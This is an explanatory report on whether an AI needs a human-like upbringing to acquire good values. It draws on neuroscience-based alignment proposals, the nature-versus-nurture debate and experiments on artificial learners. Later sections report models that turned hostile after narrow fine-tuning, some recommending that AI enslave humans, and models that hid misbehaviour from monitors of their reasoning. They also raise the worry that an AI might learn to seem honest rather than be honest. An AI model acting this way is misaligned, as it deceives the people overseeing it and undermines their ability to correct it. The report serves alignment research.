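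"Need" is also ambiguous, because company could either trigger a value or teach its content. If company only triggers the value, an engineer who understood the mechanism might switch the value on without company. If company teaches the content, the engineer has to get it from somewhere, but a recording might be enough.

### Innate drives plus life experience

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, accepts that people need social experience but doubts that an AI would need a human upbringing. He starts by dividing the brain into two subsystems, which Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes. The learning subsystem starts out nearly blank and learns from experience, like an artificial neural network. The steering subsystem, which Byrnes places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and reward signals that shape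 the learning.

He proposes that a future AI that learns as the brain does would develop pro-social goals if it had the right innate social drives and the right life experience. Engineers would first have to work out the drives behind human kindness and build them in, perhaps with the drives behind spite weakened. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he explains why he starts from human drives. If people are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably are too, and if people are not, the outlook is bad whatever anybody builds.

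Byrnes thinks human values depend on both innate drives and experience. Experience isn't enough, because people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in loving homes, and some of these cases ended in terrible injuries. Drives aren't enough either, because people from very different cultures and religions end up with different ideas of a good life. He cites feral children and a Romanian orphanage as more extreme examples. The orphanages are much better evidence than the feral children that experience matters, but his example of different cultures is the relevant one for the claim that experience affects the *content* of values.

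He is sceptical, though, about how much childhood matters in the long run. The kind of AI he has in mind would keep learning after its release. In a revision of January 2026, he recommends starting from the assumption that after long enough in the world, its behaviour will depend on its innate drives and on the world, and hardly at all on its childhood. Parents often get the behaviour they want while a child lives at home, only for the grown child to move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better.

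Byrnes calls this picture oversimplified, because an AI might do something irreversible long before the effects of its childhood wore off, or alter itself so that its early desires became permanent. The human evidence is also mixed. Deprived children largely stopped being withdrawn once they had families, but they often remained overfriendly.

As for the upbringing itself, Byrnes thinks that a loving human family would probably work for an AI that already had the right drives. He doubts that it is necessary or practical. Computer chips switch so much faster than nerve cells that he considers it plausible to run a brain-like system at 1,000 times human speed, which would fit 20 years of experience into about a week:

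20 years × 52 weeks ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1 week

People cannot talk any faster, however. If a proper upbringing took 5,000 hours of live conversation, a single copy talking day and night would need about 30 weeks (5,000 ÷ 168). Byrnes notes that ten copies could talk to ten people and pool what they learned, which might cut this to three weeks. A developer who skipped the upbringing would still finish first. That gives developers a competitive reason to skip it, but if live company turned out to be necessary, the developer who finished first would have built a worse AI.

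Byrnes therefore suggests that the AI could learn mostly by watching people, for example in videos, which a computer can play at high speed. People tend to adopt the values of those they admire. Parents can't choose whom a teenager admires, but the AI's makers could also label the people in the videos as worth admiring or not.

### Watching or taking part

In 2003 the psychologists Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu compared how infants learn speech sounds from live interaction and from recordings. Mandarin speakers read to and played with nine-month-old American infants for 12 sessions of about 25 minutes each, while a comparison group had similar sessions in English. Afterwards the infants who had live Mandarin sessions were better at telling apart two Mandarin sounds that English does not distinguish, and did about as well as infants growing up in Taiwan. Other infants who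 got the same speakers and material as video or sound alone did no better than the comparison group.

Five hours with a person taught the infants something that five hours of recordings had not. This may be because a live speaker looks at what the infant is looking at and reacts to what the infant does. A 2014 study by Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff supports this explanation. Two-year-olds learned new verbs from somebody talking to them over live video, but not from a recording of somebody talking to another child. Evidently, young children can learn through a screen if the person on it responds to them.

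These experiments count against raising a child on videos. They are weaker evidence about values, since an infant may need a responsive person to learn a consonant but not to learn that hitting is wrong. Byrnes points to the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that deliberate teaching is rare in most cultures and that children learn important skills largely by watching. But those children had someone who responded to them as infants, before they began learning this way. Harlow's caged monkeys are the closest test of watching without that early response. They could see and hear other monkeys all day but never touch them, and they became badly disturbed.

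Part of Byrnes's own theory also counts against relying on videos. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes an innate "Approval Reward" that makes it pleasant to be with someone who feels good about you and painful to be with someone who feels bad about you. It acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other, and a person in a video pays no attention to the viewer.

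His answer is that the reward generalises. People feel proud or ashamed when they only imagine what somebody they admire would think, even if that somebody is a cartoon character. In 2026 he considers both sides of whether this can last without any real contact. People's behaviour does deteriorate when they are cut off from others, or when nobody can hold them to account. He wonders whether an engineer could remove that weakness by adjusting the mechanism, and leaves the question open. If not, an AI might need company throughout its life, which goes further than the argument for raising it among people.

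### The lever and the machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, named the best-known objection to raising an AI in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The name comes from a science-fiction story in which a captain takes the lever that lets an alien ship pass through solid objects, fits it to his own ship, and gains the same ability. Yudkowsky argues that a kind upbringing, like a lever, works through machinery that responds to it, which natural selection has built into children. We overlook this machinery because every child has it, whereas upbringing varies from one child to another.

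He also argues from biology that an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold and grow the coat in response. Someone who sees the coat grow in the cold may overlook this machinery and credit only the weather. By the same reasoning, an AI that becomes kind if people treat it kindly is harder to design than one that is kind regardless. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would keep that goal even if loving parents raised it.

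Harlow's isolated males developed male-typical play without a competent male to copy, which gives some support to the idea of hidden machinery. Yudkowsky's objection defeats any plan to take an AI of unspecified design and hope that affection is enough.

It is less convincing as a claim about how much has to be built in before a mind can absorb a culture. He invites doubters to try sending a lizard to college. In 2008 no one had trained a large language model, a network that learns from enormous amounts of text. Such models have since picked up the vocabulary, manners and moral opinions of many cultures with a general-purpose learning method, so his lizard is no longer a good guide to how much culture a machine can absorb. This does not refute his claim about kindness, since a system can know what people think about kindness without being kind.

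Some who favour raising an AI among people accept the objection and plan for it. David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued in 2017 that developers should first understand human drives, then build them into an AI modelled on the brain, and only then raise it among people. They thought that drives towards social interaction might be essential for the AI's intelligence as well as its friendliness. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that they prefer brain-like designs mainly because people already know a great deal about human drives and can use this knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the training.

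The same review raises the objection that a system merely inspired by the brain may be less safe than an exact copy, because it may leave out whatever restrains humans. Jilk and colleagues replied that it will be hard to prove anything about any kind of AGI. That is fair, but it doesn't make brain-like AI safer. Their plan also depends on unfinished neuroscience. A team that understood the drives well enough to install them would probably also know what kind of social contact those drives require.

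*A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* proposes a similar developmental route for machines with bodies, building up helpful behaviour in stages. In its simulation, an agent applied what it had learned from one kind of helping to another, but such an agent is still far from a robot that cares about anyone.

### Viteri's case for nurture

Contrary to Yudkowsky, Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and training procedure matter more than the hardware, network design or learning rule. His reason is that only a small fraction of possible minds work well. The most capable AIs already share nearly the same design, and accurate image-recognition networks tend to develop the same internal features, such as curve detectors. Values are made of concepts, so he expects the pressure that makes concepts converge to make values converge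 too.

Viteri illustrates this with octopuses. To invent modern AI, octopuses would first need computers, factories and worldwide trade, all of which require cooperation in very large groups. He thinks their values would be reasonably human by then. This does not reassure him about AI, because machines are fast enough to become dangerous long before the pressure to cooperate makes them wise. He concludes that alignment researchers have to act as good parents.

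Viteri's argument is weakest in the step from cooperation to human values. He mentions that a civilisation devoted to paperclips might cooperate superbly, and he leaves the full argument to a later essay. Ants cooperate on a large scale without anything like human concern for each other.

Byrnes challenged Viteri in a long exchange under the essay. He wrote that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there. When Viteri answered that he was talking about an AI, Byrnes described a robot that wanders round the house until it finds a chessboard, then spends the next ten years playing chess against itself. The robot lives with the same family as a human child but has nothing like a human childhood. Viteri replied that a chess machine hardly counts, because an AI in his sense can adapt to many environments. Byrnes thought this assumed the conclusion by defining AI as something already rather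 human. He argued that children play with each other because they want to, and that anyone who builds an AI with the same desire has put a good deal of nature, as opposed to nurture, into it.

Byrnes had a more specific objection to Viteri's suggestion that the AI learn by predicting what it sees and hears. Such a system would learn to say "I'm hungry" in the situations where other people say it. If its makers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, because the signal wouldn't help it predict other people. Viteri proposed separating the AI's own actions from its observations. In what he called a kindergarten phase, several language models would exchange messages while each trained on different text. The honest and useful models would get more conversation, because the others would seek the information they had. Byrnes replied that children, unlike language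 models, don't start out having read the internet.

Their best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children developed without ever having seen or heard a full language. Byrnes used it to argue that children's brains contain something that prediction from examples cannot supply, since the children had no examples. Viteri guessed that networks trained first on other problems, such as finding the inputs to simple programs, might also invent a language if they could communicate. The children invented theirs after schools had brought them together, so they needed one another's company, even though none of them had a language that the others could be taught or could learn by watching.

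Byrnes finally asked about an AI that exactly copied a sociopath's brain and grew up in a normal loving home. Viteri agreed that it would become a sociopath, and revised his claim to say that nurture matters more than nature for every agent at or above some level of competence α. Byrnes replied that cruel people can be highly competent, citing William Shockley, a brilliant physicist who was vindictive to those around him. If so, α lies above the level of some very able humans. Without an estimate of α, the revised claim is close to untestable, because Viteri can answer any counterexample by raising α.

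Byrnes overstates the case a little in the same exchange when he says that sociopathy has almost nothing to do with parents. He excludes flagrant abuse and neglect, and twin studies support him within that limit, but foster care in Bucharest appeared to reduce callousness in boys.

### Simple rewards, complicated values

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, gives experience a larger role than Byrnes does. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile sets off a reward in the brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. After many such rewards, the person values the friendship.

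On this view, genes cannot specify values directly. Each brain learns its own concept of a friend or of death, and the genome cannot specify in advance which cells will store it. Genes can build only crude detectors, for a sweet taste or perhaps a smiling face, and the rest is learned from what the detectors reward. Pope and Turner use this to explain why many people, having mostly learned to help face to face, would ruin their shoes to save a drowning child in front of them but would not give the price of the shoes to save one far away.

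A baby on a ward where hardly anyone smiles would then have little chance to learn to value people. That fits the weak attachments in Bucharest and the recovery in families, where children finally got social rewards. It fits less well with overfriendliness in adults, who have had twenty years of rewards from particular people and still treat strangers too much like those people.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that the theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Twin studies find that genetic differences account for much of the variation in people's values. This genetic influence usually grows between childhood and adulthood, whereas Miller would expect it to shrink if genes set up a few simple rewards and experience then shaped the rest. Imaging studies find genetic influence on the structure of all parts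 of the brain, including those that are supposed to start out nearly blank. He also thought the argument about the genome would rule out too much, since genes can build a retina without containing a picture of one.

Pope and Turner answered that their theory concerns how genes affect values and is compatible with a heritability of about one half, since reward circuits can differ from person to person. Byrnes offered an explanation for why heritability rises with age. A girl whose genes would make authoritarian ideas attractive to her may grow up in a sheltered home and never encounter them. When she comes across them as an adult, they appeal to her. Her genes have more effect over time because she has had more experience.

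Heritability alone cannot decide between them, since genetic differences can act through learning. Miller's evidence refutes a version of the theory in which everyone has the same innate rewards, but Pope and Turner do not hold that version. His comparison with the retina is also poor, because their claim is about how a built-in circuit could recognise a concept that a brain has yet to learn. His appeal to animal research is stronger, since that research has found many specialised inherited responses. Lorenz's turkey hens, for example, mother whatever makes the call of a chick, a response that is crude, specific and inherited.

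Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. If he is right, anyone trying to build human-like drives would save a great deal of work by copying the circuits and letting experience supply the rest. If people have many more specialised drives than he thinks, builders are more likely to miss one that matters.

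Although the theory traces values to a history of rewards, Pope said in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, that he was not working on giving an AI a human history. He thought that existing training methods, which combine prediction with rewards, already resemble human learning closely enough, and that greater similarity would make little difference or do harm. A person can adopt different principles by thinking about moral philosophy, without anyone else noticing. Pope preferred a system like GPT-4, whose connections changed only when its developers trained it on material they could inspect.

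### What parents are for

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik also compares AI with children, but she focuses on the people who raise them. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she points out that humans have always had to produce intelligent, independent beings who share their values. Caregivers do this by passing on what earlier generations learned while giving children a protected space to explore. Each generation meets a somewhat different world, so children also have to be able to change their goals and even reject their parents' values. If truly autonomous machines ever appear, she writes, people will have to care for them and help them create their own goals.

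She is probably right that care does something a list of rules cannot. But parents succeed with children who already have drives much like their own, and the builders of an AI would have to provide those drives. Many alignment researchers would also be alarmed by the possibility that an AI could reject its caregivers' values, as some teenagers do. If the AI were more capable than its caregivers, its power to act on that rejection might not be as limited as a teenager's.

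Using approval to teach an AI is tricky even if the AI has the right drives. Byrnes worries that an AI brought up on a particular person's approval would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because approval always depends on how the AI seems. He would rather start with a drive unrelated to pleasing anyone, such as a dislike of being confused, and hope that it grows into pride in being truthful. He thinks his own scruples about honesty developed in roughly this way, which is a reasonable source for a hypothesis but only one case.

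All of this assumes that the AI needs human-like values. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, argues that it may not. An AI's motives only need to produce safe behaviour in the situations where it gets a chance to do harm, and the concepts and drives behind that behaviour could be quite unlike ours. He admits that some worries remain, for example that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that doesn't violate its scruples. If he is right, a developer could accept every premise about human upbringing and still build a safe AI without raising it among people. The argument for raising it that way would then apply only to those who want an AI that values what people value.

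### Language models have no infancy

Byrnes, Yudkowsky and Jilk mostly discuss machines that nobody has built. Language models differ because their training begins with the written record of human social life. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, letters, arguments and conversations. Developers then adjust it, partly with rewards based on people's judgements of its answers.

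The first stage of training is like watching without taking part. The model reads more quarrels, apologies and promises than any child could witness, but none of the people in them ever responds to it. It still learns language very well, so not every learner needs a live speaker, as Kuhl's infants did. They needed one either because they were infants or because they had only five hours of speech to learn from. The second stage is closer to interaction because people react to what the model does, though they may be rating thousands of answers from strangers' conversations and have no lasting tie to it.

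How much a model can gain from this reading depends on what human values are made of. According to *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), they are mainly concepts that people acquire through language, with simpler rewards connecting them to behaviour. The essay warns that many of its details are almost certainly wrong. If its main idea is right, text contains most of what an AI would need, except the connection to behaviour. The idea looks doubtful for the motives most important in this report. Victor of Aveyron hardly learned a word but stopped doing what upset his housekeeper, and Harlow's infant monkeys became attached to a cloth mother without any language. Language may matter more for fairness, rights and obligations, on which the evidence from deprived children is thinnest.

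Byrnes argues that a language model writes as people do because it has imitated them, whereas people behave as they do because of their own drives. He restated the point about models in the title of a July 2026 post, "LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL" (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards). If he is right, a considerate language model is not evidence that a good upbringing can make a machine considerate, or that an AI needs no upbringing, because the model has imitated adults who had already been brought up.

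An AI's developers could also separate two kinds of deprivation that occur together in an orphanage. A child on a bad ward loses both the people who would respond and most of the social life the child could have watched. With an AI, developers could keep every record of human conversation and remove all feedback from people, or keep the feedback and remove the records, and then see which motives, if any, fail to appear.

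## Experiments on artificial learners

Training large language models on records alone or on feedback alone would be very expensive. Smaller experiments bear on whether early input matters more than late input and whether norms and helpfulness can form without partners, two questions that the human evidence does not settle.

### Blurred pictures

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained an artificial neural network to sort small photographs into ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a certain number of epochs (passes through the whole set of pictures), they switched to sharp pictures and trained the network for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one that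 had seen only sharp pictures, and its final error rate was as much as three times as high.

Every network had the same 160 epochs of good input after the blur, whereas children who left institutions later had less time in a family before the tests. Achille and colleagues then blurred the pictures for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm around epoch 30, while the network was improving fastest, and little or none later. Because the blur always lasted equally long, the difference must have come from its timing, which the adoption studies could not separate from duration.

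The kind of bad input also mattered. Networks recovered fully from temporary training on upside-down pictures or scrambled labels. Random noise in place of pictures did lasting harm, but less than blur did. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blur that pictures have no fine detail. If children are at all similar, a toddler who has learned on the ward that adults are interchangeable may have more to undo than one who has learned nothing about adults. That would fit the lasting overfriendliness of some adoptees. Wrong lessons cannot explain all the effects of deprivation, though, because Harlow's monkeys were badly damaged even though they had nobody in their chambers to learn them from.

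### Competition inside the network

Biologists usually explain critical periods by chemical changes that make an ageing brain less adaptable, but a network has no such chemistry. Achille and colleagues used Fisher information to measure how strongly the network's output depended on its connections. Fisher information rose steeply early in training and then fell, and the network was most sensitive to blur when this measure was high. A network trained on blurred pictures for too long came to rely on its upper layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the pictures became sharp.

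Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the cause in a much simpler system, whose layers only multiply and add. Their network had two pathways, like two eyes. When they blocked pathway B for the first 150 epochs, pathway A learned every feature of the task, and B learned almost nothing after they reopened it. Blocking B between epochs 750 and 900 made no noticeable difference. For each feature, the last layer of a pathway changes according to

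τ dp/dt = q^(D−1) × (S − K_A − K_B)

Here p is the strength of that last layer, q the strength of each earlier layer, D the number of layers, and τ a constant that sets the speed. S is how strongly the feature should count in the answer, and K_A and K_B are what the two pathways already contribute. Once A supplies all of S, the bracket is zero, so B has no error left to learn from, however good its input. A late block is harmless because by then the two pathways have divided the feature between them and no error remains.

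Depth makes the competition between pathways more uneven. If q is 1.2 in one pathway and 1 in the other, the first learns 1.2 times as fast with two layers, but about 2.5 times as fast (1.2⁵) with six. The effect also occurs in more complex networks. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), blurring one of two sensors early in training left an ordinary image network permanently worse, even though both sensors worked well by the end.

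Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes from this winner-take-all effect. The difference resembles the one between general damage and a sensitive period in children. Competition also suggests that a habit that works well enough may block a better one. For example, an adoptee whose friendliness to strangers is usually welcomed gets few corrections. This is a guess based on networks that classify images, and late attachments such as the Czech twins' do not seem to fit it.

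### Brief training late in life

Language models seem much less fixed by their early training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 further examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class.

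The examples contained no opinions about enslaving anybody, so the model must have had that material from its earlier training, and the late examples triggered it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) support this reading. They found that such narrow training spoils some kinds of answer far more than others, and that they could predict which from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. Changing the learning schedule did not produce strong models that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. So a short period of late training can change how a model behaves across many subjects, but which changes appear depends on its earlier training.

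Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, trained very small networks in a simulated human environment and in a "sandbox" that rewarded only task completion, and varied which came first. Each network chose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct in 144 situations with different stakes. In 60 of these, the human environment never rewarded breaking the rule. Some networks met each situation about 139 times in the human environment and then about 21 times in the sandbox. Others met each situation about 14 times in the sandbox before moving to the human environment.

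The results depended on memory. Some networks kept retraining on their whole history, and those that learned to predict which action would earn a reward behaved much like a simple counter. Where the human environment never rewarded rule-breaking, such a counter breaks the rule with probability

(1 + sandbox encounters) / (2 + all encounters)

For the two orders this gives

(1 + 21) / (2 + 139 + 21) ≈ 0.14 and (1 + 14) / (2 + 14 + 139) ≈ 0.10

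The values for the networks were 0.12 and about 0.1. The formula does not include the order of events, so early experience mattered for these learners only because there was more of it. Networks trained only on the latest encounter broke the rule more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four sandbox encounters per situation, and the effect of starting in a sandbox faded just as quickly. These networks fit Byrnes's expectation that the effects of an AI's childhood will wash out.

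Brennan and colleagues call the first phase socialisation, but a formula decided which action earned a reward, and no person or other agent took part. They propose repeating the experiment on a language model, with human judges.

### Rules that only other agents enforce

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained agents alongside other learning agents. They published a later version as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), but the details here come from the 2020 paper. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, moved around a small grid for 1,000 steps and ate berries of 24 colours. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, so an agent could hardly tell which berry had poisoned it. Agents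 could also fire a "punishing beam" at each other.

In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo changed colour in the eyes of the others, though not in its own, until somebody punished it. These were the rewards:

| Event | Agent that acts | Agent that the beam hits |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | – |
| Eats a berry after the poison has taken effect | +1 | – |
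| Punishes an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 |
| Punishes a marked agent | −20 + 35 = +15 | −35 |

Poison takes away 3 points per berry, so it does more harm than a 35-point punishment once the agent has eaten about 12 more berries. But the punishment usually comes soon after the offence, which makes it much easier to learn from.

Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. In populations with a taboo on it, agents first became good at punishing offenders and only then stopped eating it. In a third set of populations, Köster and colleagues also made a harmless berry taboo. These agents spent less time poisoned, and unlike agents in some single-taboo populations, they did not go back to punishing the innocent after learning to punish accurately. The taboo on the harmless berry gave them more practice at enforcement. It also raised the group's total reward, but only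 in the middle stages of training, because every correct punishment still reduced that total by 20 points.

Other agents' sanctions therefore taught these learners something they could not work out alone. The sanctions also determined which colour the agents learned to avoid, since a taboo on a different colour would have taught them to avoid that one. However, the program decided which berries were forbidden, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers, so the experiment shows how a group can come to enforce a rule but not where rules come from.

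The experiment also weakens one test of normative behaviour, whether a child objects to cheating in a game he is not playing. These agents punished offences that had not harmed them, for a 15-point reward. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes following a norm for its benefits, such as avoiding punishment, from finding compliance rewarding in itself. The two can look identical to an observer.

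### Language models in simulated company

In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (2024, first posted in 2023), Liu, Yang and colleagues objected that language models train in social isolation. They set up three simulated societies of 100 agents each, all played by OpenAI models. One agent answered a contentious question, its neighbours rated the answer and explained their ratings, and the agent revised it. The researchers used the resulting 169,000 examples to train a small model called Alpaca, first to prefer the highly rated answers, then to write criticism, and finally to turn bad answers into good ones.

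People then rated the answers from 1 to 10. In the harder test, each question came with a harmful answer attached, to make the model more likely to repeat it.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a harmful answer attached |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca before this training | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Alpaca trained only on the approved answers | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| Trained on the same data with a ranking method | 6.40 | 6.24 |
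| All three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 |

The gains are large, but most of the table compares ways of using the same conversations, so it provides little evidence about whether conversation was necessary. More importantly, the model that improved had never been in any of the societies, because Liu and colleagues deliberately kept its base model out and trained it on the transcripts. In effect, it watched others being corrected, much as Byrnes suggests an AI could learn from videos. Its tests were sets of questions and involved no new partners.

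In later work the model takes part in conversations. Much of this work uses SOTOPIA, an environment in which two characters with their own goals talk to each other. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) rewards each remark separately and on several dimensions, because a sensible remark can occur in a conversation that fails. The trained model scored 8.31 out of 10 for reaching its character's goal, and 7.17 on the hard cases, both better than earlier methods. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B plays both characters, with up to five turns each. It learns first from existing conversations and then from rewards. GPT-5-Chat grades the result on seven criteria, including whether a character broke a social rule. *SocialRL* (2026) argues that rewarding single remarks neglects the conversation as a whole, while rewarding only the outcome gives the model little guidance during the conversation.

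A model that practises against itself may learn its partner's habits rather than how to deal with people. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) includes a suitable test, which runs four training methods through the same 450 combinations of scenario and characters with three partners: the original one, a model from another company, and a copy of the model under test. A method that keeps its lead with all three has probably learned more than one partner's habits. But the partners and the judge are all language models, so even a perfect result wouldn't show how the model deals with people.

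Simulated company can also make conversation look easier than it is. *Is this the real life?* (2024) found that one model writing both sides of a conversation did better than separate models that each played one character. Real partners, unlike the single model, do not know each other's private aims. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024), one model with no partners imagines everyone its answer might affect and criticises the answer from their points of view, which is rather like feeling ashamed before an imagined audience.

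High scores for reaching a goal also do not establish helpfulness. A swindler can reach his goals in conversation, and he may do well on the relationship between the characters, which the graders also score.

### Drives, caregivers and peers

Each experiment includes a stand-in for an innate drive, a caregiver or a peer, but none includes all three in a form that resembles what a child experiences.

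| Experiment | In place of innate drive | In place of a caregiver | In place of peers | Where the parallel breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achille and colleagues | Correction of wrong labels | The supply of pictures | None | Nothing responds to the learner |
| Brennan and colleagues | Reward, or correction of wrong predictions | A formula for human judgement | None | Socialisation without company |
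| Köster and colleagues | Points for berries and punishments | None | Other learners with beams | The program sets the rules and pays the enforcers |
| Liu and colleagues | Training to prefer high ratings | Older models that rate answers | None that the learner meets | The learner only reads the transcripts |
| *One Model, All Roles* | The grader's score | Existing conversations | A copy of itself | The learner has already read about human life |

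The largest gap is in the column for caregivers. None of these learners has a particular partner whose loss would matter to it, so the experiments barely test attachment. The language models were also trained on text written by adults before they interacted with any partner, and so were the models that rate them.

### Copies and motives

A developer can save a network, copy it and train each copy differently, which allows a better experiment than any with identical twins. The networks trained on blurred pictures stayed impaired through 160 epochs of good ones, but a developer could have restarted from a copy saved before the blur, which is impossible with a child.

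Even with perfect copies, good behaviour in a test does not show what motivated it. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

Brennan and colleagues provide a cleaner example with small networks, some of which had learned to predict which action people would reward and others to repeat whatever had earned them a reward. In situations where people never rewarded breaking the rule, both kinds almost always kept it as long as the task was worth no more than 3 units, the highest value in training. The researchers then raised the value to 6. Among the networks that retrained on their whole history, those that predicted rewards broke the rule 9 per cent of the time, while those that repeated rewarded actions broke it 69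 per cent of the time.
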